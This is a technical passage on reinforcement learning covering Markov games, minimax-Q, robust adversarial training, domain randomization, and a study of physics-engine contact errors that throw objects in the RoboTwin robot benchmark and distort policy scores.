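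In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) argued against using MDPs for several learning agents because an MDP can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. The proof that Q-learning converges also relies on their behavior being fixed.

A designer could restore the Markov property by adding the opponent's current policy, and whatever else its learning depends on, to the state. This is rarely practical, because the agent can't observe these things. It would also change the problem, because the agent's best policy might then be to lose on purpose for a while so that the opponent learns a worse policy.

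### Markov games

*A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov game as one in which each player has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the transition probabilities depend on the joint action, which contains one action from every player. For two players choosing actions a and b, the transition function is P(s′ | s, a, b). Markov games extend Shapley's stochastic games to any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. A Markov game with a single state is a one-shot game such as rock-paper-scissors.

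In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, the minimax policy replaces the optimal policy. Let Q(s, a, b) be the value of the joint action (a, b) when both players play perfectly afterward. Then

V(s) = max over π of min over b of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, b)

where π ranges over probability distributions on the agent's actions. The agent may have to choose at random, because the opponent acts at the same time and would exploit a predictable choice. In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and k be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. The agent's expected score is p − k against rock, k − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These add up to 0, so they can't all be positive, and no policy can guarantee more than 0. Choosing each with probability ⅓ guarantees exactly 0.

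If the players' interests are not strictly opposed, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. When all players but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an MDP, by the same construction as before. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if each player's policy is optimal in the MDP that player faces. There can be several equilibria. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

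Littman compared the two kinds of learning on a soccer game played on a grid of 4 by 5 squares. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and the game carries them out in random order. His minimax-Q algorithm is Q-learning with the maximum replaced by the minimax formula above. He trained both algorithms for a million steps, against either a random opponent or another learner of the same kind. He then froze each policy and trained a new "challenger" to beat it. The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

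| Algorithm and training opponent | Against random play | Against a hand-written program | Against its challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-Q, random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Q-learning against a random opponent solved its MDP almost perfectly but never won against the challenger. Q-learning finds a deterministic policy, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defense. Littman attributes the 76.3 score to luck, because the policy that earned it happened to have a defense that stopped the hand-written program. A true minimax policy would break even with its challenger. The minimax-Q learners did not, so they had not finished learning.

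Chess and Go need less than this, because the players take turns and can see each other's moves. The usual model for them is the alternating Markov game, which DeepMind used for its Go program AlphaGo. It differs from Russell and Norvig's game in two ways. The function f(s, a, ξ) that gives the next state also takes a random input ξ, such as a dice roll, and players can receive rewards before the end. In a zero-sum game without chance, in which only the ending pays, the value for the player to move is

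v(s) = max over a of −v(f(s, a))

The minus sign replaces PLAYER, because a position that is good for the next player is bad for the one who has just moved. Nim therefore needs only one value per heap size, whereas the earlier table needed separate entries for MAX's turn and MIN's.

An alternating game has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but a program that learns from sampled games must still handle the opponent's replies correctly. *Adversarial Policy Gradient for Alternating Markov Games* points out that methods taken from MDPs estimate the mean over the replies, whereas the game requires the minimum. If a player takes one stone from three and the opponent replies at random, the mean is 0 and the minimum is −1.

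### Nature as a player

In backgammon, the dice act as a third player. Game programmers represent each roll with a chance node in the game tree, whose value is the average over the possible rolls, weighted by their probabilities. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes an MDP as a tree of this kind, in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's. The Nim example has the same kind of tree, with a random opponent in place of the dice. Turning a game into an MDP therefore means replacing each minimum over the opponent's moves with an average.

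Nature can also take the role of MIN. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observe that errors in a simulator act like extra forces on the robot. For example, more friction than expected acts like a force against the direction of motion. They therefore train a second agent, the adversary, to push the robot so that it fails. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, which makes this a zero-sum Markov game.

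In the inverted pendulum task, where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushes on the pole's center. If the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of motion, so the cart has to speed up and may run out of track.

The designer has to limit the adversary's strength. A sideways force w on the center of the CartPole-v1 pole adds w to the push in the horizontal balance and w·l·cos θ to the torque about the hinge. For an upright pole at rest, the numerator of the formula for α becomes −F/1.1 + 9.09w, so a force of 1 N on the pole cancels the agent's 10 N push on the cart. If the pole leans 12°, about 0.77 N is enough, because gravity also pulls the pole over. An adversary that can push with more than 1 N can always make the pole fall, and the agent then has nothing to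 learn.

Pinto and colleagues trained the two agents in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. A permanently fixed adversary would have made the game an MDP again, and the robot could have learned to beat only that adversary. In tests without disturbances, their best policies scored higher than those from ordinary training on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), slightly lower on Swimmer and Hopper, and the same on the pendulum. Their policies also lost less reward when the robots' mass or friction differed from the training values.

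Control theorists had used the same idea in continuous time, where it is called a differential game. Both players act on the motion, ds/dt = f(s, a, w), and the value satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with a minimum added:

maxₐ min_w [ r(s, a, w) + ∇V∗(s)·f(s, a, w) + (ln γ)·V∗(s) ] = 0

Baird's one-number problem shows the effect. Suppose nature adds w to the rate of change, so that ds/dt = a + w, and the reward rate is −s² − a² + c²w², where c sets the penalty on nature's push. Without discounting, if V(s) = −ks², the agent's best action is a = −ks, nature's best push is w = ks/c², and the equation reduces to k² = 1/(1 − 1/c²). As c grows, k approaches 1, which is Baird's original solution. At c = 2, k is about 1.15, so the agent corrects errors about 15% harder. At c = 1 or below there is no solution, because the penalty on nature's push is too small for the agent to keep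 up.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also try to limit the adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They found that a strong adversary keeps a simulated walker in fallen positions, from which it learns little, so they penalize the adversary when the walker is already close to falling. With this penalty the game is no longer zero-sum, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Against a new adversary trained to beat the finished policy, their walker scored 300, compared with 258 for the original method. Scores varied by about 50 between the five training runs, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

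### Average case or worst case

A designer can treat the same physical uncertainty as a chance node or as a MIN node. Suppose a robot will walk on carpet or ice, with a 10% chance of ice. Walking fast earns 10 on carpet and −20 on ice, while walking slowly earns 5 on either. Walking fast is optimal with a chance node because it has the higher average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, but walking slowly is optimal with a MIN node because it has the better worst case.

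An intermediate criterion, conditional value at risk, averages over only the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, the worst outcomes for fast walking are half on ice and half on carpet, so it scores −5. Fast walking is the better choice only if α is above 0.6. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) cites the EPOpt method, which optimizes this measure over a set of simulated models, as the forerunner of Pinto's adversary.

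The average-case approach is called domain randomization. The simulator draws masses, friction and delays at random, and the policy maximizes the average result. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two alternatives for linear systems whose parameters a designer estimates from N experiments. The first treats the estimate as exact. The second, robust control, compares each controller with the best one for each plausible set of parameters, and chooses the controller whose largest shortfall is smallest.

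With enough data, domain randomization and treating the estimate as exact both approach the best achievable cost at the fastest possible rate, with a gap proportional to 1/N. The gap for robust control also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but its bound has a larger constant because the method guards against unlikely cases. Robust control does better when data are scarce, since it can stabilize a system that the designer knows only roughly.

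Averaging can also make a policy cautious. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained on very different dynamics may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so move conservatively even on the robot it was designed for. Both approaches require the designer to state in advance what could vary, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out. For example, training against an adversary that can only push the pole doesn't prepare the agent for a delayed motor.

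It can also matter whether nature chooses once or at every step. A pole's mass stays the same throughout an episode, but an adversary can change its push at any time. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) builds on Iyengar's 2005 result that, if the agent's policy depends only on the current state, a nature that may change its choice at every step does no more harm than one that must always make the same choice in the same situation. This follows from applying the reduction described earlier to nature. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an MDP, and every MDP has an optimal policy that always chooses the same action in the same state.

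This result assumes that nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. A pole with a single unknown mass doesn't fit this assumption. The model would let nature make the pole heavy in one state and light in another, which would exaggerate the danger. If the mass is fixed, an agent with memory can also do better than one without, because it can infer the mass from how the pole responds.

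*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates robust MDPs to two kinds of game. If nature chooses separately for each state and action, the game has perfect information, and nature moves after seeing the agent's action. If nature chooses for each state as a whole, the two players move at the same time.

### When everyone moves at once

Agents in a physical system act simultaneously, not in turns. Two robots in the same room, for example, both exert forces throughout the control interval, so PLAYER(s) has no single value and the transition function has to take a joint action.

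*Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (Srivastava and Surana, 2020) uses this form for two aircraft, each trying to get behind the other.

| Component | Two aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| State | (x₁, x₂), the position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft |
| Joint action | one maneuver each: left, straight or right |
| Transition | T(s, a₁, a₂) = (f(x₁, a₁), f(x₂, a₂)), where f is the flight model |
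| Terminal states | Z₁ or Z₂, where Zᵢ means that aircraft i is within a set range of distances, flying almost straight at the other, while the other is flying almost straight away |
| Reward for aircraft 1 | 1 in Z₁, −1 in Z₂, 0 elsewhere |

The two aircraft can't both win at the same time as long as the limits on the two angles add up to less than 180°, because an aircraft flying towards its opponent can't also be flying away from it.

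Letting the aircraft take turns allows an ordinary game-tree search, but it can change the value of the game. Suppose that in some position the pursuer gains 1 by turning the same way as its target and loses 1 otherwise. If the pursuer chooses first, the target turns the other way and the value to the pursuer is −1, while if the target chooses first, the value is +1. When both choose at once, each should turn left or right with equal probability, and the value is 0. Srivastava and Surana note that a program that reveals its move first learns to play too defensively, and one that moves second learns to play too aggressively. Their search instead chooses the two moves independently and has a branch for each pair of moves, which gives nine branches per step.

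The order matters less as the control interval shrinks, because a player who guessed wrong can respond at the next decision. In the differential game above, the order doesn't matter because a and w appear in separate terms, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped.

### The agent-environment cycle

A program usually has to update simultaneous players one after another. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model that makes this order explicit. Exactly one agent acts at each step, and the environment counts as agent 0. Each player's move changes the state deterministically, and all randomness in the state comes from agent 0's steps. A next-agent function ν(s, i, a, j) gives the probability that agent j acts next after agent i takes action a in state s. This function generalizes PLAYER and can also describe card games such as Uno, where a card can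 reverse the order of play.

Terry and colleagues prove that the model can represent any simultaneous game. With N players, the first N steps only store their actions, and agent 0 then carries them all out together. The players don't see the stored actions, so the effect is the same as if they had all acted at once. PettingZoo, a library of environments for several agents, uses this model.

They developed it after finding two faults in widely used environments, which they attribute to treating the agents as if they all moved at once. In the first, Pursuit, eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders on a grid. The program moved the pursuers, then moved the evaders at random, and only then checked for captures. A pursuer could therefore surround an evader and get no reward because the evader then moved away. Swapping two lines of code removed this random part of the reward. Over four training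 runs, the total reward rose by an average of 22% with one algorithm and 16% with another. Some of that increase may come from counting more captures, if each version was scored by its own rule.

The second fault, in the Cleanup environment, went unnoticed for years. Agents clean a polluted river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. If two agents fire in the same step, the program fires agent 1's beam first, and agent 2's beam can then pass over the tile that agent 1 has just cleaned and reach the next one. With the same positions and actions, swapping the agents' numbers can reduce the tiles cleaned from two to one. The observation agent 2 used to choose its action is also out of date by the time its beam fires.

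Under the agent-environment cycle, agent 2 would observe the river again before acting, so its observation would be current. The result would still depend on who went first, but the rules would make the order explicit. A physics engine doesn't need to order the players' forces, since it can add them all up before advancing the motion. Terry and colleagues acknowledge that an interface that takes all the actions together can be faster for truly simultaneous environments, because it needs fewer function calls.

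## Transitions: a physics engine in the place of the rules

In chess, the rules determine RESULT(s, a), so anyone who knows them can find the bug in a program that lets a bishop move along a file. In a control problem, a physics engine computes the transitions by approximating how bodies move, and the agent can't tell a wrong next state from a right one. The errors were small for the cart and pole, which touch nothing else, but most robot tasks involve contact. When a gripper closes on a cup, the engine must calculate at every step which surfaces touch and how hard they press on each other, and its errors in these calculations can be large.

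### One physics step

MuJoCo and PhysX, the engines behind many robot simulators, go through the same stages in each step.

1. Collision detection. From the positions of all the bodies, the engine finds the pairs of shapes that touch or nearly touch. For each contact it computes a location, a direction and a distance, which is negative if the shapes overlap.
2. Contact forces. A solver looks for forces that stop the bodies from passing through each other and that produce friction.
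3. Integration. The engine uses the resulting accelerations to update the velocities, and the velocities to update the positions.

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of its manual, writes the problem of the middle stage as

M·v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here v̇ lists the accelerations of all the joints and free objects, M is their inertia, c collects gravity and the forces that come from the motion itself, and τ contains the motor forces and other applied forces. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into their effects on the joints. The equations for the cart and pole needed no f. With contacts, f is the only unknown besides v̇, and it is hard to find because each contact force depends on the others.

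Two blocks of equal mass, one on top of the other, show the difficulty. With a step of 4 ms, gravity alone would give both blocks a downward speed of u = 0.039 m/s. A simple solver corrects one contact at a time. It first corrects the contact with the floor, which stops the lower block, and then the contact between the blocks, which shares the upper block's momentum so that both move down at u/2. Each further sweep through the two contacts halves the speed, so after four sweeps it is u/16. If the solver starts with the upper contact instead, four sweeps leave the lower block at rest and the upper one moving down at u/8.

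By default, PhysX's solver makes four sweeps that correct both positions and velocities, and one more that corrects only velocities. According to PhysX's *Simulation* chapter, reordering the contacts can change the outcome. The number of sweeps and the order of the contacts are therefore part of the transition function, as the choice of Euler method was for the cart and pole. The velocities PhysX returns may not match the distance an object moved during the step, because they exclude the correction for overlap.

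### Soft contact and hard contact

Solid bodies can't occupy the same space, so the laws of mechanics don't determine what happens next when a can is 2 cm inside the wall of a basket. This problem never arises in chess, where legal moves lead only to legal positions. It arises often in physics engines, because a fast object can sink into another between two steps, or a designer may have placed the objects badly. The transition function still has to return a next state, and the two engines return different ones.

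PhysX uses hard contact and tries to remove the whole overlap within one step. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that overlapping bodies "may explode" as a result. Removing an overlap d in a step of length h requires a speed of d/h. For 21.5 mm and 4 ms, that is 5.4 m/s, enough to throw an object 1.5 m into the air. A setting called the maximum depenetration velocity caps this speed.

MuJoCo uses soft contact, which acts like a stiff, damped spring and spreads the correction over several steps. If the same overlap takes 38.6 ms to disappear, the object moves at 0.56 m/s and rises less than 2 cm.

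Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, compared the engines on one scene, with the same shapes, masses and 4 ms step in both. They put a light can at 300 positions in and around the wall and floor of a basket, overlapping the basket by at least 5 mm in nearly every case, and simulated half a second from each position. They counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and ended at least 4 cm away.

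| Engine and setting | Thrown | Median exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhysX, original settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 3.3 |
| PhysX, more solver sweeps | 90% | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
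| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

Adding solver sweeps nearly doubled the exit speed here because the solver removed the impossible overlap more thoroughly, although more sweeps usually make a simulation more accurate. With the original settings, PhysX's median exit speed also jumped from 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm to 9.4 m/s for deeper ones.

MuJoCo's developers argue that soft contact is more realistic as well as easier to compute. Every real material deforms a little, and with perfectly hard bodies and friction the equations of motion may have no well-defined solution in continuous time. Solving hard contact with friction exactly is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and engines rely on approximations. The soft problem has a single solution. The developers acknowledge one drawback: an object has to lift slightly before it starts to slide. They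 are defending their own design, but the can example supports their practical point that an error does less damage when the engine spreads it over time.

### A can thrown out of its basket

RoboTwin 2.0 is a benchmark that scores robot control programs on simulated two-arm tasks, using the physics engine PhysX. One task is to place a can in a basket. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA, a neural network that predicts future video together with the robot's actions. In one episode, LingBot-VA put the can in the basket and let go. In one 4 ms step, the can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

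The launch happens between two camera frames, so a video doesn't reveal its cause. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, a tool that records every body's position, velocity and contacts at each physics step while the benchmark's own code runs unchanged. It looks for contact artifacts, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity explains. An object has to meet all of these conditions:

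- It touched another body in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step, about nine times what gravity adds. In the next 240 ms it travels at least 4 cm, and either flies freely or keeps colliding violently with its container.
- Its peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed of a free fall from the height Δz that it dropped. This condition cleared all 20 flagged events in a task where the robot drops bottles into a bin.
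- It moves at least 1.5 times as fast as any body through which the robot could have pushed it, such as a basket that the robot shoves with bread inside.

Five robotics engineers judged clips from the can task without knowing where each clip came from. They found 37 of 40 flagged motions physically implausible, and none of 20 other fast motions.

To find out whether an artifact decided an episode, Zhou and colleagues had to repeat the episode exactly. PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, so they couldn't save the state shortly before the artifact and continue from there. Restored runs drifted from the originals by millimeters to centimeters. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, this happens because the engine keeps internal contact data from step to step and has no way to save it. A program that tries two different actions at step 10,000, as minimax would,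 may have to simulate the first 10,000 steps twice.

SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. In a test on 96 failed episodes totaling 2.42 million steps, every recorded number matched to the last bit. The replay also has to restore data outside the usual physics state. For example, RoboTwin's success check reads the commanded gripper opening, and without that value only 7 of 12 replays of a bowl-stacking task gave the right outcome. On LIBERO, a MuJoCo benchmark, all 400 replays that included the solver's recorded warm start were exact, while none of the 33 without it were.

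A rerun is a replay with one parameter changed 0.1 s before the artifact. Everything before that moment is identical, so any difference in outcome comes from the change. LingBot-VA failed the can task 21 times with an artifact. With a depenetration limit of 1 m/s, 18 of the 21 replays succeeded. With a heavier can 14 succeeded, and with more solver sweeps 12 did, but the can still left its place faster. Changing a parameter from the first step does not isolate the cause, because the two failures without an artifact then also became successes.

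### The overlap that did not exist

At the start of an artifact, PhysX reported that the can and the basket overlapped by a median of 21.5 mm. But the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step, and in the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two shapes were a median of 15 mm apart.

PhysX finds the closest points of two shapes with an iterative method that works on triangles. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin if

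|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in meters. The product |ab × ac| is twice the triangle's area, so the test rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm². The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall can produce such triangles. The search then stops early with the wrong points, and the next routine measures to the wrong side of a piece. It adds the gap between the shapes to the thickness of the piece and reports the sum as an overlap, which the solver duly removes in one step.

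PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, but RoboTwin's simulator still uses the older version. Zhou and colleagues recomputed 20 false contacts and 4 real ones outside the simulator. The old threshold reproduced all 24, and the new one kept only the 4 real ones. They then changed only the threshold in the simulator and ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, a hand-written program that knows where every object is, on 60 starting scenes per task. Episodes with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on stacking three bowls.

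### Corrected scores

Artifacts were concentrated in five tasks where the robot places objects in thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. In the other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained one. Another 19 episodes on the five tasks succeeded despite an artifact, for example because a can landed back in the basket.

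The engine's errors change the distribution of initial states as well as the transitions, because RoboTwin tests a policy on a starting scene only if the scripted demonstration succeeds there. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them an artifact occurred during the demonstration.

Zhou and colleagues scored LingBot-VA and a second program, HyVLA, in several ways.

| Treatment of episodes with an artifact | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
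| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the recorded outcome | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Count the outcome of a replay with limited depenetration | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Run new episodes with the limit on throughout | 87.1% | 78.4% |
| Run new episodes with the repaired threshold | 98% | 94% |

Counting the recorded outcome attributes every thrown can to the policy. The replay score keeps the recorded actions, although the robot would have acted differently if the can had stayed put. This matters because 10 of LingBot-VA's 19 successes with an artifact became failures on replay. Excluding the episodes with artifacts assumes that they were no harder than the rest. Keeping the depenetration limit on throughout changes every contact in the task, and LingBot-VA's success rate at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%.

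The repaired engine gives the most convincing score because it corrects the error at its source. In the same series of tests, LingBot-VA had succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes with the original engine. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks, with 719 successes out of 780 compared with 721 before. On the five container tasks, the repair removed HyVLA's lead but didn't put LingBot-VA ahead. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes with the repaired engine, the same 98% as LingBot-VA.

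The reruns are strong evidence about individual episodes. Applying the same brief depenetration limit to 133 episodes without an artifact changed none of their outcomes, so the limit doesn't turn failures into successes at random. The study is weaker evidence about simulators in general, since the cause is known in detail only for RoboTwin. On RoboLab and RoboDojo, two other PhysX benchmarks, a reviewer found a real artifact in only 26% and 30% of the flagged episodes, respectively. Correcting for these artifacts raised two programs' scores on RoboLab only from 28.1% to 28.5% and from 8.8% to 9.1%. The tests cover trained policies, so they don't measure how much such errors distort learning, although a learning agent may exploit them for reward.

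SimuGuard also detects only sudden motion, so an object that slides a little too easily would pass all its conditions. The team needed a separate rule to find objects that stuck to an open gripper on RoboLab. That rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, but only half of the 20 clips the team checked showed a real fault.

MuJoCo makes mistakes too, though they tend to be slower. In one LIBERO episode, it computed that a mug was 243 mm deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm, and the mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s. LIBERO stores 2,000 initial states, and in 650 of them objects start inside the floor or table, by as much as 37.7 mm. Unlike a board game, the simulation can start from an illegal position. The engine pushes the objects out, and they settle before the agent acts. The program tested on LIBERO succeeded slightly more often from these 650 states (96.2%)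 than from the others (94.8%).

### When the same inputs give the same result

SimuGuard's replays work because the engines are deterministic under certain conditions. Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots on PhysX, describes these conditions on its page *Reproducibility and Determinism*. Scenes made of rigid bodies and jointed robots give identical results on the same hardware and software version. Results can differ on other hardware, and PhysX doesn't guarantee determinism at all for cloth and other soft bodies.

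The hardware matters because computers round every result, so the order of operations affects the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may change the order of operations if the program changes simulation settings during a run.

According to PhysX's *Simulation* chapter, adding or removing an object can also change how the rest of the scene moves, even if nothing interacts with it. Under these settings, a cup on a distant table is part of the state. An optional mode removes this dependence but makes the simulation somewhat slower. The physics engine Rapier has a mode that gives identical results on different processors and operating systems, but it can't be combined with one of the engine's options for processing several numbers at once, so determinism across hardware requires giving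 up some speed.

Tiny differences matter because, as MuJoCo's developers note, they grow exponentially in many physical systems. According to the equations of motion near vertical, the lean of the pole on the cart doubles about every 0.17 s if nobody pushes the cart. A starting lean of 10⁻¹⁶ rad, about the rounding error of a double-precision number near 1, reaches the 12° limit after about nine seconds. A starting lean of 10⁻⁷ rad, about the single-precision error, takes less than four.

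An agent that pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning prevents this growth. It may then push differently in two runs with slightly different rounding, but the pole stays up in both. The effect of a small difference therefore depends on both the policy and the physics.

For example, repairing the PhysX threshold also changes ordinary contacts during a grasp, so a replay of old motor commands gradually drifts away from the recording. Of LingBot-VA's 197 successful episodes without an artifact, 27 failed when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same commands in the repaired engine. When LingBot-VA chose new actions in that engine, it succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes. A fixed list of commands depends on the exact transitions it was made for because, unlike a policy, it can't respond to the object's current position.

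### Deterministic or stochastic?

A designer can use a stochastic model even when the physics engine is deterministic. The choice depends on what information the state includes and what the model is for.

The deterministic model is better for finding errors. Zhou and colleagues could trace a particular failure to the solver only because everything before the change was identical. If they had treated the 22 m/s launch as a random event with some probability, they would not have looked for its cause. Ejections also depend on how the can lies against the wall, so a policy could learn to place the can where they are rarer.

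A stochastic model is better for predicting scores. LingBot-VA samples its actions at random, so its results vary even when the engine is deterministic. Three runs of 30 episodes on the can task gave 23, 24 and 20 successes, and 15 of the 37 starting scenes led to success in some runs and failure in others. Zhou and colleagues returned to a point one second before the artifact in each of the 21 failures and let LingBot-VA choose new actions with the physics unchanged, and ten of the attempts succeeded. A single recorded episode is therefore weak evidence of how good the policy is from a given state.

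A stochastic model also suits learning better, even when the policy's random seed is fixed. The agent cannot distinguish many internal states that differ only in their last digits or stored contacts. If some of these states lead to a can at rest and others to a can in flight, the agent's best prediction is a probability. An MDP covers both the deterministic and the stochastic description. The designer has to avoid repeatedly giving a learner exactly the same sequence of states, because it may learn a list of commands that works only for that sequence.

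### One simulator among many

Even an engine without numerical errors would need values that the designer doesn't know exactly, such as masses, friction and motor delays. Each setting ξ of these values defines a transition function P_ξ(s′ | s, a), so a simulator with adjustable settings is a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards. The best policy for one of these MDPs may do badly in another. On the can task, LingBot-VA succeeded in 74.4% of episodes with RoboTwin's 10 g can and in 95.6% with a 100 g can. The 95% interval for the difference is 10 to 33 percentage points.

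Domain randomization, the averaging approach that competes with training against an adversary, uses the whole family. If the simulator draws ξ from a distribution D at the start of each training episode, the objective is

max over π of E over ξ ~ D of [ expected return of π under P_ξ ]

The agent doesn't observe ξ, so this is a POMDP whose full state is (s, ξ), with ξ constant during the episode.

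It matters that ξ stays constant during an episode. Suppose a robot has to slide a block so that it stops 0.5 m away, and the friction coefficient μ is 0.2 on some floors and 0.6 on others. A block with initial speed v stops after v²/(2μg). If the simulator draws a new μ at every physics step, the two values average out to 0.4, and a speed of 1.98 m/s brings the block to the target almost every time. On a real floor, the same push sends the block either 1 m or 0.33 m, so the robot would score almost perfectly in training and miss on every floor. If the simulator draws μ once per episode, the agent has to deal with the difference between floors, and with memory it can estimate μ from a test push.

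Isaac Lab also advises designers to randomize surface materials only when they set up the scene, because changing them while the simulation runs on a graphics processor can make results irreproducible and cause simulation errors.

Domain randomization assumes that the real robot resembles some member of the family. This covers wrong values of ξ, but not equations of the wrong form or mistakes in the engine. The guarantees that Fujinami and colleagues proved for it, for instance, apply to linear systems in which only the parameters are uncertain. In the 300-position test of the can in the basket, making the can ten times heavier left the share of thrown cans at about 90%, so randomizing its mass would have produced a family in which nearly every member has the same fault. The actual cause was a constant in compiled code, and a designer would have had to vary the depenetration limit or the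 contact settings, which belong to the solver, not the can.

Designers can reduce the uncertainty instead of widening D, which can make the policy too cautious. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses calibrating simulators with real data and training on simulated and real data together, as well as randomization.

### Simulated and real scores

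Some policies trained in simulation work on real machines, as the Go1 policy of Sukhija and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues instead examined whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as tests on a real robot.

They tested five models on the container tasks in simulation and on a two-armed robot. The real tasks were stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket, with ten attempts at each.

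| Model | Successes on the real robot, of 30 | In the original engine, of 100 | In the repaired engine, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

The rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.40 with the original engine to 0.97 with the repaired one, but the top four models are within 4 successes of each other on the real robot, so a few lucky attempts could reorder them. With another 200 episodes in the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 290 of 300, or 96.7%, which would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and reduce the correlation to about 0.87. The repair probably improved the ranking, but only StarVLA's last place is clear, and the original engine also ranked it last.

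The models also differed between the two settings, because Zhou and colleagues trained each one further on 100 real demonstrations per task before the real tests. The results can therefore help in choosing a model, but they do not show how well a policy trained only in simulation would do on the robot.

In a larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran eight models on seven of RoboDojo's simulated tasks and compared their performance with the benchmark's public results for real robots.

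| Model | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternW0 | 39.7% | 31.7% |
| OpenWAM | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| π0.5 | 17.1% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| π0 | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The rank correlation is 0.81, so the simulator is useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but it is unreliable for individual models. X-VLA's success rate on real robots is only a fifth of its rate in simulation, while InternVLA-A1's is more than three times its simulated rate. Removing the episodes with contact artifacts doesn't change the order of any two models, because nearly all of them would count as failures for programs that rarely succeed anyway. Here the difference between simulation and reality must come mostly from something other than thrown objects.

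## Terminal tests: endings that belong to the task and endings that do not

A physics engine can compute next states indefinitely, so the designer of a control task must decide when it ends. In chess, the rules supply TERMINAL-TEST, and checkmate is a property of the position. CartPole-v1 ends when the pole tips past 12° or the cart leaves the track, and both conditions can be checked from the state. It also ends after 500 steps, a limit the experimenter chose to keep episodes short, but the state does not include the step count.

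Towers and colleagues call an ending a termination if it depends on the state the agent has reached, and a truncation if time ran out. They give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best driver may cross the line too fast for the next bend, since they won't have to take it. If it is a truncation, the driver should drive the last lap as though the race went on, which loses some time.

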